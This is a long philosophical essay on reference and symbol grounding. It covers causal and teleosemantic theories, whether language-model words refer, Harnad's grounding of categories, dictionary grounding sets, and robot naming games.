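In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam asked whether a thought could be about something just because the thought resembled it. He imagined people on a planet without trees. A passing spaceship drops a picture of a tree, and they wonder whether it shows a building or some kind of animal. When they remember it later, their mental images are exactly like Ana's image of a tree, but they are not thinking about trees. The picture might still connect them with trees through whoever made it, so Putnam changed the story. In the new version, accidentally spilled paint made the picture, and only an unintended resemblance connects these people with trees.

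He then made the same point about whole minds. He imagined a universe where all thinking creatures are brains in vats, and a computer feeds them experiences just like ours. The machinery exists by cosmic accident, so no engineer who had seen a tree ever programmed it. When one of these brains thinks "there is a tree in front of me", the thought is linked to its other thoughts and its sensations just as Ana's would be. Putnam argued that its word "tree" still doesn't refer to trees, because neither the brain nor anything that ever influenced it has had any contact with them. It might refer instead to the tree-like images, the electrical impulses that produce them or some feature of the computer's program.

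If a surgeon had moved Ana's brain to a vat only last night, her current experiences would come from the computer, but "tree" in her thoughts would still refer to trees, at least for a while, because she learned the word among trees. Reference in these cases therefore depends on a past connection rather than present contact.

### How a name gets from one speaker to another

Kripke sketched how such a connection might work in lectures he gave in 1970. With Putnam's addition about experts, the causal theory has three parts:

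- First naming: somebody introduces a word for a thing or a kind of thing, by pointing at an example or describing it.
- Passing on: other people hear the word and use it, intending to refer to the same thing as the people they got it from. They pass it on in turn.
- Deference: speakers leave it to people who know more to settle what the word does and doesn't apply to.

A speaker at the end of the chain can be almost entirely wrong about the referent. Mandelkern and Linzen describe a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which credited him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, yet when he texts a friend that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Following Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen point out that Luke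 could even be wrong to think that people in Peano's day called him "Peano". If both men had been called Georg Kreisel in their lifetimes and got their present names only later, Luke would still be referring to Peano.

Presumably no one held a naming ceremony for "tree", and Kripke offered his story only as a picture. Gareth Evans showed in 1973 that the picture can also go wrong. "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood it and applied it to the island, and everyone since has used it for the island, although they all meant to use the word as others did. So a word's referent also depends on what people have mostly been dealing with when they used the word, and it is not always the thing at the start of the causal chain.

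### Too many causes

Dennis Stampe's work in 1977 helped to start the current interest in causal theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. He gives the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph resembles both twins equally, but it is a picture only of Judy. The natural explanation is that Judy stood in front of the camera, though the photographer, the lens and the light also helped to cause the picture, and it is not a picture of any of them.

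A causal theory has to specify which link in the causal chain is the referent, something Harman's long-arm roles did not do. The causes of Ana's saying "tree" include the acorn that the oak grew from and the parents who taught her the word. Going back to the first naming does not help, because someone who points at an oak and says "let's call that a tree" is also pointing at an oak, a plant and some bark. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny called this the qua problem. The namer apparently has to think of the thing as a tree, and not as an oak or as bark, so the namer must already have a thought about trees.

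Mistakes are a further problem. Suppose Ana sees a plastic tree at dusk and calls it a "tree". If the word refers to whatever causes her to say it, then it also refers to plastic trees, and what she said was true. Fodor replied that plastic trees make Ana say "tree" only because real trees do, whereas real trees would make her say it even if plastic ones didn't. He concluded that the word refers to the cause on which the others depend. This gives the right answer but leaves open why the dependence runs in that direction. The obvious explanation is that Ana uses "tree" to mean tree and mistakes the plastic one for a real one, but Fodor could not appeal to this without assuming what he wanted to explain.

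### What the frog's eye is for

Biologists distinguish between what a thing does and what it is supposed to do. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, since ancestors whose hearts pumped well survived to have offspring. So pumping is the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping still has that function but fails to perform it. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others built teleosemantics, a theory of representation, on this idea. On their view, an internal state represents what evolution or learning selected it to respond to or carry information about.

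Frogs are the standard example. When a fly crosses a frog's field of vision, certain cells in the frog's retina fire and its tongue shoots out. The same thing happens when someone flicks a small pellet past it. Frogs have these cells because, over many generations, snapping when they fired brought in food. Snapping at a pellet brings in no food, so we can call that response a mistake without relying on anybody's interpretation of the frog.

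Biological function also helps pick out which cause is the referent. Light and a pattern on the retina were present every time, but frogs didn't feed on them. The function also doesn't depend on what usually sets the cells off. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that an animal may benefit from a predator detector that is nearly always wrong, because missing one predator can be fatal and a false alarm does little harm. If rustling leaves usually set the detector off, a theory that identified the referent with the usual cause would imply that the detector represents rustling leaves.

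Teleosemanticists disagree about what exactly the frog represents. For Millikan, it represents food, because food had to be there for the tongue to do its job. For Neander, it represents what its visual system evolved to respond to, which is something small, dark and moving. On her view, the frog sees the pellet correctly but fails to eat. Fodor thought that natural selection could not decide the matter, because the small, dark, moving things in the frog's pond were the flies. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard such worries as misguided if theories of content are scientific explanations. That is reasonable for frogs, since we only need to explain how they catch food. But "tree", "plant" and "oak" have different referents even for people who have seen only oaks, and a theory of reference for human words has to explain these differences.

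Nicholas Shea has argued that learning with feedback, like evolution, can create functions. This matters for words, since nobody evolved a state for "tree". As a child, Ana may have called a lamp post a "tree" and heard an adult correct her. She also climbed trees and picked apples from them. The state that now prompts her to say "tree" survived this training because it correlated with trees. She may never have encountered a plastic tree, but some of what she did with trees, such as picking apples, would have failed with one. This gives some reason to count it as an error when she calls a plastic tree a "tree".

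### Swampman and democracy

Donald Davidson published the best-known objection to tying reference to such histories in 1987, although he did not intend it as one. In his thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, rearranges other matter into an exact copy of him. The copy walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson thought that Swampman couldn't mean anything by his words because he had never learned them. Many people find this conclusion absurd. If Swampman walks round an oak and says it needs pruning, he seems to be talking about the oak.

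Teleosemanticists mostly accept the consequence. They can add that it is short-lived, because Shea's functions come from learning, and Swampman has a history of his own once he has pruned a few trees and learned from his mistakes. The dispute is then about his first hours in a case that will never happen, which would be an odd reason to reject a theory of actual frogs and people. The case is more useful for comparing teleosemantics with inferentialism. Swampman draws every inference that Davidson would have drawn, recognises trees as well as he did and acts on what he sees. Anyone who is sure that his word "tree" refers at once must think that these present abilities are enough for reference and that history matters only as the usual way of getting them.

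The word "democracy" raises a more practical difficulty. Detecting democracies did not help our ancestors survive, and we can't learn the concept from how democracies look or smell. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that people get such concepts through social practices and from what others tell them. On Millikan's related account, a public word stays in use because speakers and hearers both gain from using it in a certain way. But people can gain from a word without using it to keep track of anything. One-party states call themselves democracies, and the practice presumably persists because it lends them some legitimacy. To explain why the claim is false, we rely on inferences, such as that if a country is a democracy, votes decide who governs and the government can lose. Number words raise a similar problem, because the number seven has never caused anyone to say "seven". Causal and biological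 theories work best for words like "fly" and "tree", while inferentialism works best for logical words like "and".

### Block's two factors

One could therefore combine the two kinds of theory, as Block's two-factor theory does by pairing a short-arm inferential role with a separately determined reference. "Water" has the same inferential role for Ana and Twin Ana, so both go to the tap when thirsty, but their words differ in reference, so different liquids make their sentences true. Likewise, if Ana and Ben each think "I am about to be run over", both jump back, though they are thinking about different people.

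Fodor and Lepore asked what connects the two factors, inferential role and reference. If they are separate, it seems that some sentence could have the inferential role of "four is a prime number" and be true if and only if water is wet. Nobody could believe such a thing, and it is hard to say what believing it would involve. A theory that divides meaning into role and reference should explain why the two don't combine at random.

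Block answered that inferential role comes first, because it determines what kind of reference a word has. If names refer through causal chains, this is because of how people reason with them. Luke would give up the belief that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete if historians corrected him, but he would go on using "Peano" for the same man. If "water" refers to the substance in the local lakes, whatever its chemistry, this is because speakers would stop calling something water if its composition turned out to differ from that of the local substance. On this view, a role is like a rule for getting from an environment to a referent. The rule for "water" gives H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, but it could not give a prime number in either place.

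This is a good answer to Fodor and Lepore, and it also explains why the causal theory works for some words and not for others. People don't use "seven" as they use "Peano", so nobody should look for the cause of the first use of "seven". But the rule for "water" mentions lakes, and it can determine a referent only if "lake" in the rule refers to actual lakes and not to whatever it refers to under some permutation. A word's role can determine which kind of causal connection matters for it, but the connection has to exist, and some words must have it without relying on a rule stated in other words.

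### Luke and the language model

A text-trained language model has had no direct contact with trees, although nearly all its training data came from people who have. In 1981, Putnam considered a similar machine that could converse as well as a person but had no eyes, ears or limbs. He denied that its talk of apples referred to apples, because nothing in the machine would change if apples ceased to exist, and two such machines could go on talking about them forever.

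Mandelkern and Linzen use the causal theory, which Putnam helped to develop, to argue for nearly the opposite. Suppose that a model trains on the sentence Luke read and then produces "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". The fact that the model received only strings of characters does not show that it can't refer to Peano, because Luke received only a string of characters too. The string's history led back to Peano, and that was enough for Luke to refer to him, although Luke knew nothing of this history and would have sent the same text if every other trace of Peano had vanished. By contrast, if ants crawling over a beach happened to form the same sentence, it would not be about anyone.

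On this view, whether a model can refer to Peano depends on whether it belongs to a community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to prove that it does, but they reject some reasons for denying it. Perhaps a speaker must be able to draw some of the usual inferences, such as the one from "elm" to "tree". That would not exclude language models, since they learn connections between words best. Others argue that reference requires intentions. According to *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, any expression allows many interpretations, only a speaker's intentions and other attitudes can select one, and language models have no such attitudes. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke intends to speak truly, and so to refer to whoever proved incompleteness, but he refers to Peano all the same. This shows that detailed intentions don't fix reference,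 but Luke may still need the simpler intention to use a name as others use it, which Kripke included in his account. It is unclear whether a model has anything of that kind.

### Photocopies and a new name for Robespierre

Perhaps a language model's words can refer to things even if the model is not a speaker. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald consider the view that language models are tools for passing on what people have written, like libraries and photocopiers. If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copies refers to the poet, although nobody meant to copy the page. They call this derivative reference, because it depends on the reference of the word the biographer wrote.

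Language models also produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a much simpler program, which copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word it prints refers to what the original did. But if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would be as meaningless as if the wind had blown sand into that shape. Modern models, by contrast, produce sentences that people can understand because they trained on such sentences, and they would produce gibberish if they had trained on gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a new sentence can inherit from the training texts both the reference of its words and whatever binds words into a sentence.

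By this standard, "tree" in a model's output refers to trees, but so does "tree" on a photocopy. Harnad called the meaning of words in a book parasitic, and the same is true of words on a photocopy. Derivative reference therefore makes a model's sentences true or false, but it doesn't answer his question about what symbols mean to the system itself.

Lederman and Mahowald then give a case that copying can't explain. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and relate some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no one in the training data had used it for him. One could say it works like "Jack the Ripper" in Lewis's example, because the description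 picks out Robespierre using words that have inherited their reference. But the detective in that example decides to use the name in that way. If the model made such a decision about "Marion Starlight", it is not much like a library, and if nobody did, it is unclear why the name should refer to anyone.

Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest way to supply the missing intention is to credit models with beliefs and intentions, on the theory that a system has these whenever they explain its behaviour well. This is close to Dennett's view of meaning. They reject the idea that the intention comes from the person who wrote the prompt, because the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had happened to generate the prompt. If readers supplied the intention, a frog that had evolved to croak something like "rain" the night before a wet day would be speaking English, since listeners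 could learn about the weather from it.

### Functions for vectors

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for reference inside the model. Their vector grounding problem is Harnad's problem applied to the lists of numbers, or vectors, with which a language model computes. Linking these to images would only connect one kind of representation with another, they argue, so they borrow two conditions from teleosemantics:

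- Causal information: a state of the model must carry information about something in the world, if only through a long and indirect chain.
- Selection: evolution, learning or training must have favoured the state because it carries that information.

The first condition is easy to meet. What people write about trees depends on what trees are like, so the text carries information about trees, and training passes some of it on to the model. The model's connection to trees is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, and they can still think about it.

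Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning as the selection process. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further on people's judgments of its answers, rewarding factual accuracy among other things. If an internal state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers about trees, it has the function of carrying information about trees. The model can still be wrong about trees, just as a frog can mistake a pellet for a fly.

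They argue more tentatively that predicting text is sometimes enough. Because there are far more possible descriptions than situations, a model may predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising phrases. Researchers trained a small model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and it developed internal states that matched the positions of the pieces. When the researchers altered one of these states, as if a piece had changed sides, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the new position.

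Because their account is historical, Coelho Mollo and Millière have to accept a version of the Swampman case. If an untrained model happened by chance to have the same numbers inside it as a fully trained one, it would produce the same sentences, but its states would not be about anything. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod raises a more realistic objection, that it is odd for a minor adjustment like fine-tuning to determine whether there is meaning when models are already impressive without it. Lederman and Mahowald object on similar grounds. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning doesn't depend on impressive output, since some very simple animals have meaningful states. The reply is fair, and the two sides may not disagree much, because sentences from a model without fine-tuning can refer to trees in the way a photocopied sentence does, even if nothing inside the model has the function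 of tracking trees.

### Trees or texts about trees

The question of which link in the causal chain is the referent also arises for language models, because both trees and texts about trees are among the causes of a model's states. Training rewards a state for helping to predict the next word, whether the sentence comes from a botany textbook or a novel about a talking oak. The model can therefore predict words about a tree correctly when no such tree exists, whereas a frog's tongue strike succeeds only when there is food. Othello-GPT avoids this problem because it is trained on lists of legal moves, which always match the state of the game, while ordinary text often departs from the facts.

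Several writers conclude that models represent language rather than the world. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, not that Paris is the capital of France. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) reports Quentin Ruyant's similar conclusion that models represent which language is appropriate, not how the world is. This seems the better description of a model that has only learned to predict, at least outside domains like board games.

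Fine-tuning for accuracy brings in the facts, but only through people's opinions of the answers. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the model therefore only borrows its connection with the world from these raters. Hunger corrects a frog whose eyes mislead it, but if the raters all believed that bamboo was a tree, training would reward the model for agreeing with them. This is a strong objection, but if borrowing of any kind rules out reference, many human words don't refer either. Children learn "elm", if they learn it at all, from adults who approve or disapprove of what they say, and "democracy" entirely from other people. Cojocariu replies that children already have contact with the world, including cats and fires, before they learn any words for it, and that language only coordinates with this contact. The objection therefore depends on whether all borrowed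 reference must rest on some that the system has for itself. It also applies less to training whose outcome doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Coelho Mollo and Millière now consider models that control robots the more interesting case, because the training described in their 2026 summary keeps internal states that lead to successful actions. Attaching a language model to a robot without changing the model through such training would add nothing.

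Cojocariu adds two comparisons. The first is a photograph of a cat. It preserves the layout and colours of the scene, and the cat caused the image, but he thinks no one would say that the photograph refers to the cat. Stampe's twins suggest that the photograph's causal history does give it a subject, since it is of this cat and not of another that looks the same, though it can't be wrong about the cat in the way that a belief can. In the second comparison, settlers on Mars take along a model trained on Earth. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because there is no air to breathe there, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. This is a serious failing in an adviser, but a grandmother on Earth might give the same advice in a letter, and her word "outside" would still refer. The model's failure to adjust to the change therefore does not show that its words refer to nothing.

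Reynolds separates reference from the ability to correct errors. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that models' words refer, but thinks nothing follows about whether models can detect and repair new errors. A claim that a blood sample contains a certain amount of lead has the same truth conditions whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a model that has learned what such reports look like, but only the instrument could be corrected by the actual sample. Reynolds calls a system's ability to find and fix new discrepancies corrective control, and notes that search tools, sensors and running code can each supply some of it for suitable tasks. On this view, Putnam was right that his machine would not detect the disappearance of apples, but wrong to conclude that it could not refer to them.

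Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models may have derivative reference but objects to the picture of a word that "hooks onto" a thing. A causal chain from "Paris" to Paris does not explain how a model tells the French city from the one in Texas during a conversation. Rhee proposes that reference is a profile, which includes the descriptions, inferences and corrections that speakers use to keep track of what they are discussing. This is a good account of how people and models use a name once it has a referent, and it shows that inferential role can explain something that causal history can't. It is less convincing as an account of what fixes the referent, because Luke refers to Peano when he uses the name "Peano", even though nearly everything in his profile for it fits Gödel.

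Causal history and function may give different referents for the same output. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that, because models learn under unusual pressures, their internal states may not represent the things that human concepts do. Training might favour a state that responds to trees and to other things people tend to discuss in the same way, such as hedges and large shrubs. The model's word "tree" would then refer to trees, because of how the people who wrote the training texts used it, while the state that produced the word would represent the wider group.

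## Learning categories through the senses and building other words on them

Evolution or training may favour an internal state because it tracks trees, but that doesn't explain how a learner comes to tell trees from everything else it sees. Harnad considered this the hard part of the grounding problem, and in 1990 he sketched a solution. The learner uses its senses to sort things into categories, then names the categories. It combines these names into descriptions, which give meaning to words for things it has never seen.

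### From horses to zebras

Harnad begins with two human abilities. People can discriminate, which means judging whether two things look the same and how different they are. They can also identify things, for instance by calling every horse a "horse" and never calling a mule one. People can discriminate without identifying, as when Ana sees that two leaves have different shapes without knowing which tree either came from.

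Harnad proposes that people discriminate between things using iconic representations, or icons, which are internal copies that preserve the shape of what reaches the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. Ana's brain compares two horses by superimposing their icons and registering how well they match. Icons are no use for identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. The shapes that horses cast from every angle merge with those of mules and donkeys, with no gap between the kinds.

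Identification therefore requires categorical representations, which keep only the features of an icon that reliably distinguish members of a category from whatever the learner might confuse with them. Some may be innate, but evolution couldn't anticipate every category people would need, so people must learn most of them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn them. It would receive an icon, produce a name, get feedback on whether the name was right, and adjust how much weight it gave to each feature. After enough corrections, it would name things correctly.

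What the network learns depends on the alternatives it has been shown. A child who has seen only trees and lamp posts could identify trees by their leaves, but would need better features after seeing a fern. Harnad accepts that learning resolves such confusions only provisionally. If Ana has never seen a plastic tree, her detector for trees may well respond to one. Harnad says that the connection between a detector and the things it picks out is purely causal, but in that case plastic trees seem to belong to the category, since they trigger it too. He would do better to appeal to the corrections Ana received while learning. On Shea's theory of learned functions, those corrections give the detector the function of responding to trees, so responding to a plastic one is a mistake.

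Harnad denies that the word "horse" means horse at this stage. An icon doesn't mean a horse any more than the image in a camera does. A categorical representation picks out horses, but a system with nothing else has only "an inert taxonomy". It reliably produces "horse" when a horse is present, but we have no reason to interpret this as the statement "this is a horse", since the system has no words for "this" and "is" and can't combine "horse" with other words. Brandom says much the same about the parrot that squawks "that's red". So Harnad, though a critic of purely symbolic theories, agrees with inferentialists that a name needs a place among other words before it means anything. But he requires only that the system combine names into statements about which things belong to which categories, whereas Brandom also requires speakers who can give reasons and answer for what they say.

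Suppose a learner who can identify horses and stripes is told that "zebra" means "horse" and "stripes" together. She could then recognise a zebra the first time she saw one. According to Harnad, "zebra" inherits its connection with the world from the two words that define it, and a system could produce the rest of a language in the same way. The definition is a little too simple, since a horse painted with stripes would also fit it. But the example shows how a word can get a referent from other words, provided that those words already have theirs.

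Harnad's system differs from an ordinary computer program, whose rules operate only on the arbitrary shapes of its symbols. How Harnad's system handles "zebra" also depends on what horses and stripes look like, because its detectors for them affect when it applies the word. If we moved only the symbols to another machine, they would lose their connection to zebras.

Angelo Cangelosi, Harnad and colleagues tested this transfer in a small simulation, which Taddeo and Floridi describe in detail in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005). Their neural network had 49 input units that served as a retina and six more for words. The researchers showed it circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles of various sizes, and trained it first to sort the shapes and then to name them. Finally, they taught it to associate those names with new words, such as "square" with "symmetric", so that the new words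 became connected to shapes through the old ones. They called learning from experience "toil" and learning from other words "theft", because the second provides a category without the work of learning it from experience. Associating two names is still much simpler than understanding a description. In a later review, *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi suggests that the step from names for things to relations among symbols is the part of the problem that needs the most research.

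### What grounding leaves out

Harnad proposed two tests for a grounded system. It must meet the definition of a symbol system and be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He wrote that if a system passes both tests, its symbols have meaning for the system itself, not only for the people who interpret it. He added that this doesn't guarantee that the system has "subjective meaning".

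Harnad expands on this reservation in *Language writ large* (2025), a dialogue with the language model GPT-4. He says that meaning and understanding each have two sides. One is what people can do, such as name a cat, describe it and act on what others say about it. The other is what it feels like to understand that the cat is on the mat. Sensorimotor grounding, the ability to pick out a word's referents and interact with them, is part of what people can do.

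This makes the Chinese Room argument weaker against a robot. Searle could take the computer's place because a program is the same whoever runs it. But seeing and moving depend on particular physical equipment, so Searle couldn't become a robot by following its rules. On this view, the man inside the robot's head does only part of what the robot does, so his failure to understand Chinese is little evidence about the robot. Harnad leaves open whether the robot would understand, because it might do everything that people do without feeling anything. He adds that nobody can say why people feel either, since the ability to do all these things seems enough to explain their behaviour. His theory is therefore an account of how "tree" could be connected with trees. He doesn't claim that it explains understanding the word, because he thinks understanding also has to feel like something.

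### How many words the senses must supply

If people can learn words from other words, they may need to learn only a few through experience. Harnad and colleagues in Montreal examined dictionaries to find out how few. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) treat each word as a point and draw an arrow to it from every word in its definition. A grounding set is a set of words from which a reader could learn all the others by looking them up in the right order.

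Here is a dictionary with five entries, which keeps only the important words of each definition:

- tree: plant, wood
- wood: tree
- plant: grow
- grow: plant
- forest: tree

Suppose we teach a reader "tree" by showing her some trees. She can then learn "wood" and "forest" from a dictionary, but not "plant" or "grow", because each is defined only by the other. If we teach her "plant" instead, she can learn "grow" but not "tree", because the definition of "tree" contains "wood" and she needs "tree" to learn "wood". If we teach her "grow", she can learn "plant" but nothing more. If we teach her only "wood" or only "forest", she can't learn any of the other words. No single word is enough, but if we teach her both "wood" and "grow", she can learn "plant" from "grow", "tree" from "plant" and "wood", and "forest" from "tree".

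The dictionary contains two circles, one between "tree" and "wood" and the other between "plant" and "grow". They have no word in common, so a grounding set needs at least one word from each. Any such pair will do, which gives four smallest sets. Alexandre Blondin Massé and colleagues proved in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) that, in every dictionary, a set of words is a grounding set exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle. If the reader knows no word in some circle, she can't learn any of them, since each depends on another that she doesn't know. If she knows a word in every circle, some unknown word must have a definition she fully understands. Otherwise every unknown word would have another unknown word in its definition, and she could go from one to the next without end. Since the dictionary is finite, she would eventually return to a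 word she had already visited, which would complete a circle of unknown words.

Finding the smallest grounding set of a large dictionary is very hard, because no known method avoids a search that can grow exponentially. The researchers made it easier by first deleting words that no definition uses, such as "forest", and repeating this until no more could go. They called what remained the kernel. They found these sizes:

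| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The sets for the two larger dictionaries are only close to the smallest possible, even after several days of computing. In each dictionary, about one word in seventy is enough to define the rest. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for people with limited English, and their editors meant to write every definition using a list of 2,000 words. They didn't always keep to it, but a grounding set needs only about a fifth as many words as the list.

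Most of the kernel is a large core whose words people can define using only other words in the core, as with "plant" and "grow" in the small dictionary. Around it are small groups like "tree" and "wood", which also depend on other words in the kernel. People learn the core words earlier and use them more often than the rest of the dictionary, while the surrounding groups contain more words for concrete things. Each smallest set takes some words from the core and some from these groups. These patterns fit the idea that people start with words they can learn by experience, but the differences are modest. Children may also learn some words early just because they hear them often, and the data can't separate these explanations.

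The study doesn't show which words people learn through their senses, because each dictionary has an enormous number of smallest sets. It also assumes that a reader who knows every word in a definition can learn the defined word, however poor the definition is. A definition using only "plant" and "wood" would fit "shrub" as well as "tree", so a reader who knew both words would still not know how a shrub differs from a tree. If many definitions are like this, people need experience of many more than 373 things.

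*Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning* (2025) explains that earlier studies also used only the first definition of each word, because it is hard to program a computer to work out which sense of a word a definition uses. The researchers left out words such as "if" and "of" because they were interested in words that name categories. Leaving these words out makes the grounding sets look more self-sufficient than they are, since a reader who knew "horse" and "stripes" but not "and" or "with" could not learn "zebra" from a definition.

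Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues expect people to go on mixing experience with description throughout their lives. They call it almost certainly false that people learn one grounding set by experience and everything else by definition, but they insist that the first words must come from experience. The dictionaries alone don't prove this, because they show only that nobody can learn every word by definition. An inferentialist can say that children learn "plant" and "grow" together, without definitions, as physics students learn "force" and "mass". The permutation argument gives a better reason to accept the researchers' claim, since words that people learn only in relation to one another could refer to almost anything.

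### Robots that make up words for colours

Harnad's learner gets category names from somebody who already knows them. Luc Steels wanted robots that could do without this help. He thought people had done the important work for earlier robots. In the early 1970s, a robot called Shakey could obey a command to approach a big pyramid in the next room, but its programmers had decided what "big" and "pyramid" meant and how to recognise big things and pyramids. Steels thought that robots that learn from labelled examples don't solve the problem either, because people choose the examples and supply the words.

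Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, describes a game in which robots invent their own names for colours. Two robots walk up to a table with several colour samples on it. One robot, the speaker, picks a sample without revealing which. It looks for a colour category that fits this sample and none of the others, and says its word for that category. The other robot, the hearer, finds the category it associates with the word and points to the sample that category fits. The game succeeds if this is the sample the speaker picked.

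The robots start without any categories or words. A category consists of a typical colour and a region of similar colours around it. If the samples are red, green and blue and the speaker has picked red, it needs a category whose region includes the red sample and excludes the other two. If it has no such category, it creates one. If it has no word for the category, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado", and says it. A hearer that doesn't know the word learns from the failed game which sample it was for. Each robot also scores every link between a word and a category. After a success, it raises the score of the link it used and lowers the scores of competing links. After a failure, it lowers the score of the link it used. The robots therefore use successful words more, which makes those words succeed more often, and the group settles on a shared vocabulary.

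In one experiment, twenty of these artificial speakers eventually succeeded in almost every game. Their colour categories became more alike, though never identical. When they only practised telling colours apart and didn't talk about them, their categories differed much more. Steels concluded that the grounding problem was solved, since the speakers had made up both the categories and the words and connected them to the world through cameras.

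This is impressive, because nobody told the robots what "wabado" should mean. But the words in the colour game are connected only with things, whereas those in Harnad's dictionary are connected only with other words. A robot can respond to a colour by saying "wabado" and respond to "wabado" by pointing, but it can't infer anything from the word, not even that the sample isn't "bolima". By Harnad's standard, the robots have a shared taxonomy that still lacks meaning. Steels has also done experiments with spatial words and grammar, which begin to supply relations between words. He concedes that some words, such as "serendipity", will never get their meaning through perception, and makes his claim only for words that could.

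### Whether the designer supplied the meaning

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi judge solutions like these by a strict standard they call the zero semantical commitment condition. A system must not start with any meaning built in or receive any from outside. It may have sensors, motors, memory and ways of learning, as long as none of these already involves meaning. Taddeo and Floridi examined eight proposals from the fifteen years after Harnad's paper and concluded that all failed.

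Harnad's own proposal fails because the neural network that learns categories depends on people. If people train the network by correcting it, they decide in advance which things belong together. If it finds patterns without correction, its designers still have to bias it toward some features over others, and somebody has to check whether the groups it forms make sense. The simulation with squares and circles fails more obviously, since a trainer who knew the right names taught them to the network.

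Taddeo and Floridi wrote before Steels published his claim, but they discuss a similar guessing game that Paul Vogt used. They object that the game shows how two robots can come to share meanings but assumes that each already has some. Using the game to explain where meaning comes from would be like trying to make Harnad's dictionary task easier by having more people attempt it. This objection is less persuasive against Steels, because his robots form new categories when the game requires them. Müller makes a better objection to Steels, which is that the designers decided what counts as success.

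In *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), Taddeo and Floridi offer a solution that they believe meets their own condition. They describe a two-part robot that moves around a laboratory and has light sensors. One part deals with the surroundings, and each kind of thing it does or detects puts it into a particular internal state, such as one state for dark places and another for light ones. The other part observes these states and attaches a symbol to each. At first, the meaning of a symbol is just the internal state. Any goals the robot has play no part in giving its symbols meaning. Groups of such robots could later develop a shared language through a process like evolution.

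Müller argues that this leaves Taddeo and Floridi with a dilemma. If the robot has no goals, nothing it does is better or worse than anything else, so it can't use a symbol wrongly and is no more a symbol user than a sunflower that turns towards the sun. If it has goals that make some uses right and others wrong, then by Taddeo and Floridi's standard somebody has supplied meaning from outside. Müller concludes that no system can meet the condition. Another problem with their solution is that if a symbol means an internal state of the robot, it isn't yet a symbol for dark places. Likewise, "tree" shouldn't name something going on in Ana.

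The condition is reasonable in part but too strict overall. A theory of how meaning arises should not assume that something already has meaning, but it can assume that a system has goals, because having a goal doesn't require meaning. Frogs evolved to catch food through natural selection, which involves no thought about food, and we can describe what earns a robot a higher score without mentioning what its words refer to. Ruling out help from competent speakers is reasonable if we want to explain the first words anyone ever used. It is too strict as a test of whether a particular speaker's words have meaning, since children would fail it. Ana, for example, learned "tree" partly because an adult told her that a lamp post wasn't one.

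Harnad's account can also meet much of the objection by appealing to feedback from the consequences of what we do. As Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues point out, animals have categories without having names. To have a category is to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, such as eat it or run away from it. Someone who gathers mushrooms and becomes ill after eating the red ones can learn to tell them from the others without a teacher to correct her, and she can attach a name later.

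### Chalmers's two tiers

Harnad builds "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes" by definition, but few words have good definitions. Philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose Ben looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and concludes that it is three o'clock. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but most people would say he doesn't know it. Philosophers have repaired the definition many times, and others have found new counterexamples. Chalmers thinks definitions usually meet counterexamples like this. He also notes that people are good at judging cases even when they can't give a definition. If someone describes the stopped clock in enough detail, they can tell that Ben doesn't know the time.

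Chalmers uses this ability to construct a two-tiered inferentialism. The first tier contains a small number of basic concepts that don't get their content by inference from other concepts. All other concepts belong to the second tier, and inferences fix their content in the following way:

- Describe a way the world might be, using only basic concepts.
- Ask what someone who has mastered the concept would infer about it from the description, given enough time and thought. For example, does the description imply that there is a tree in the field?
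- Do the same for every other way the world might be. The result is a rule that gives the concept's referents in each case. Chalmers calls it a primary intension.

For "water", the rule gives H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, as Block's rule did. But Block's rule needed other words, such as "lake", that already referred to something. Chalmers's first tier is meant to ensure that such a chain of words ends in concepts that refer.

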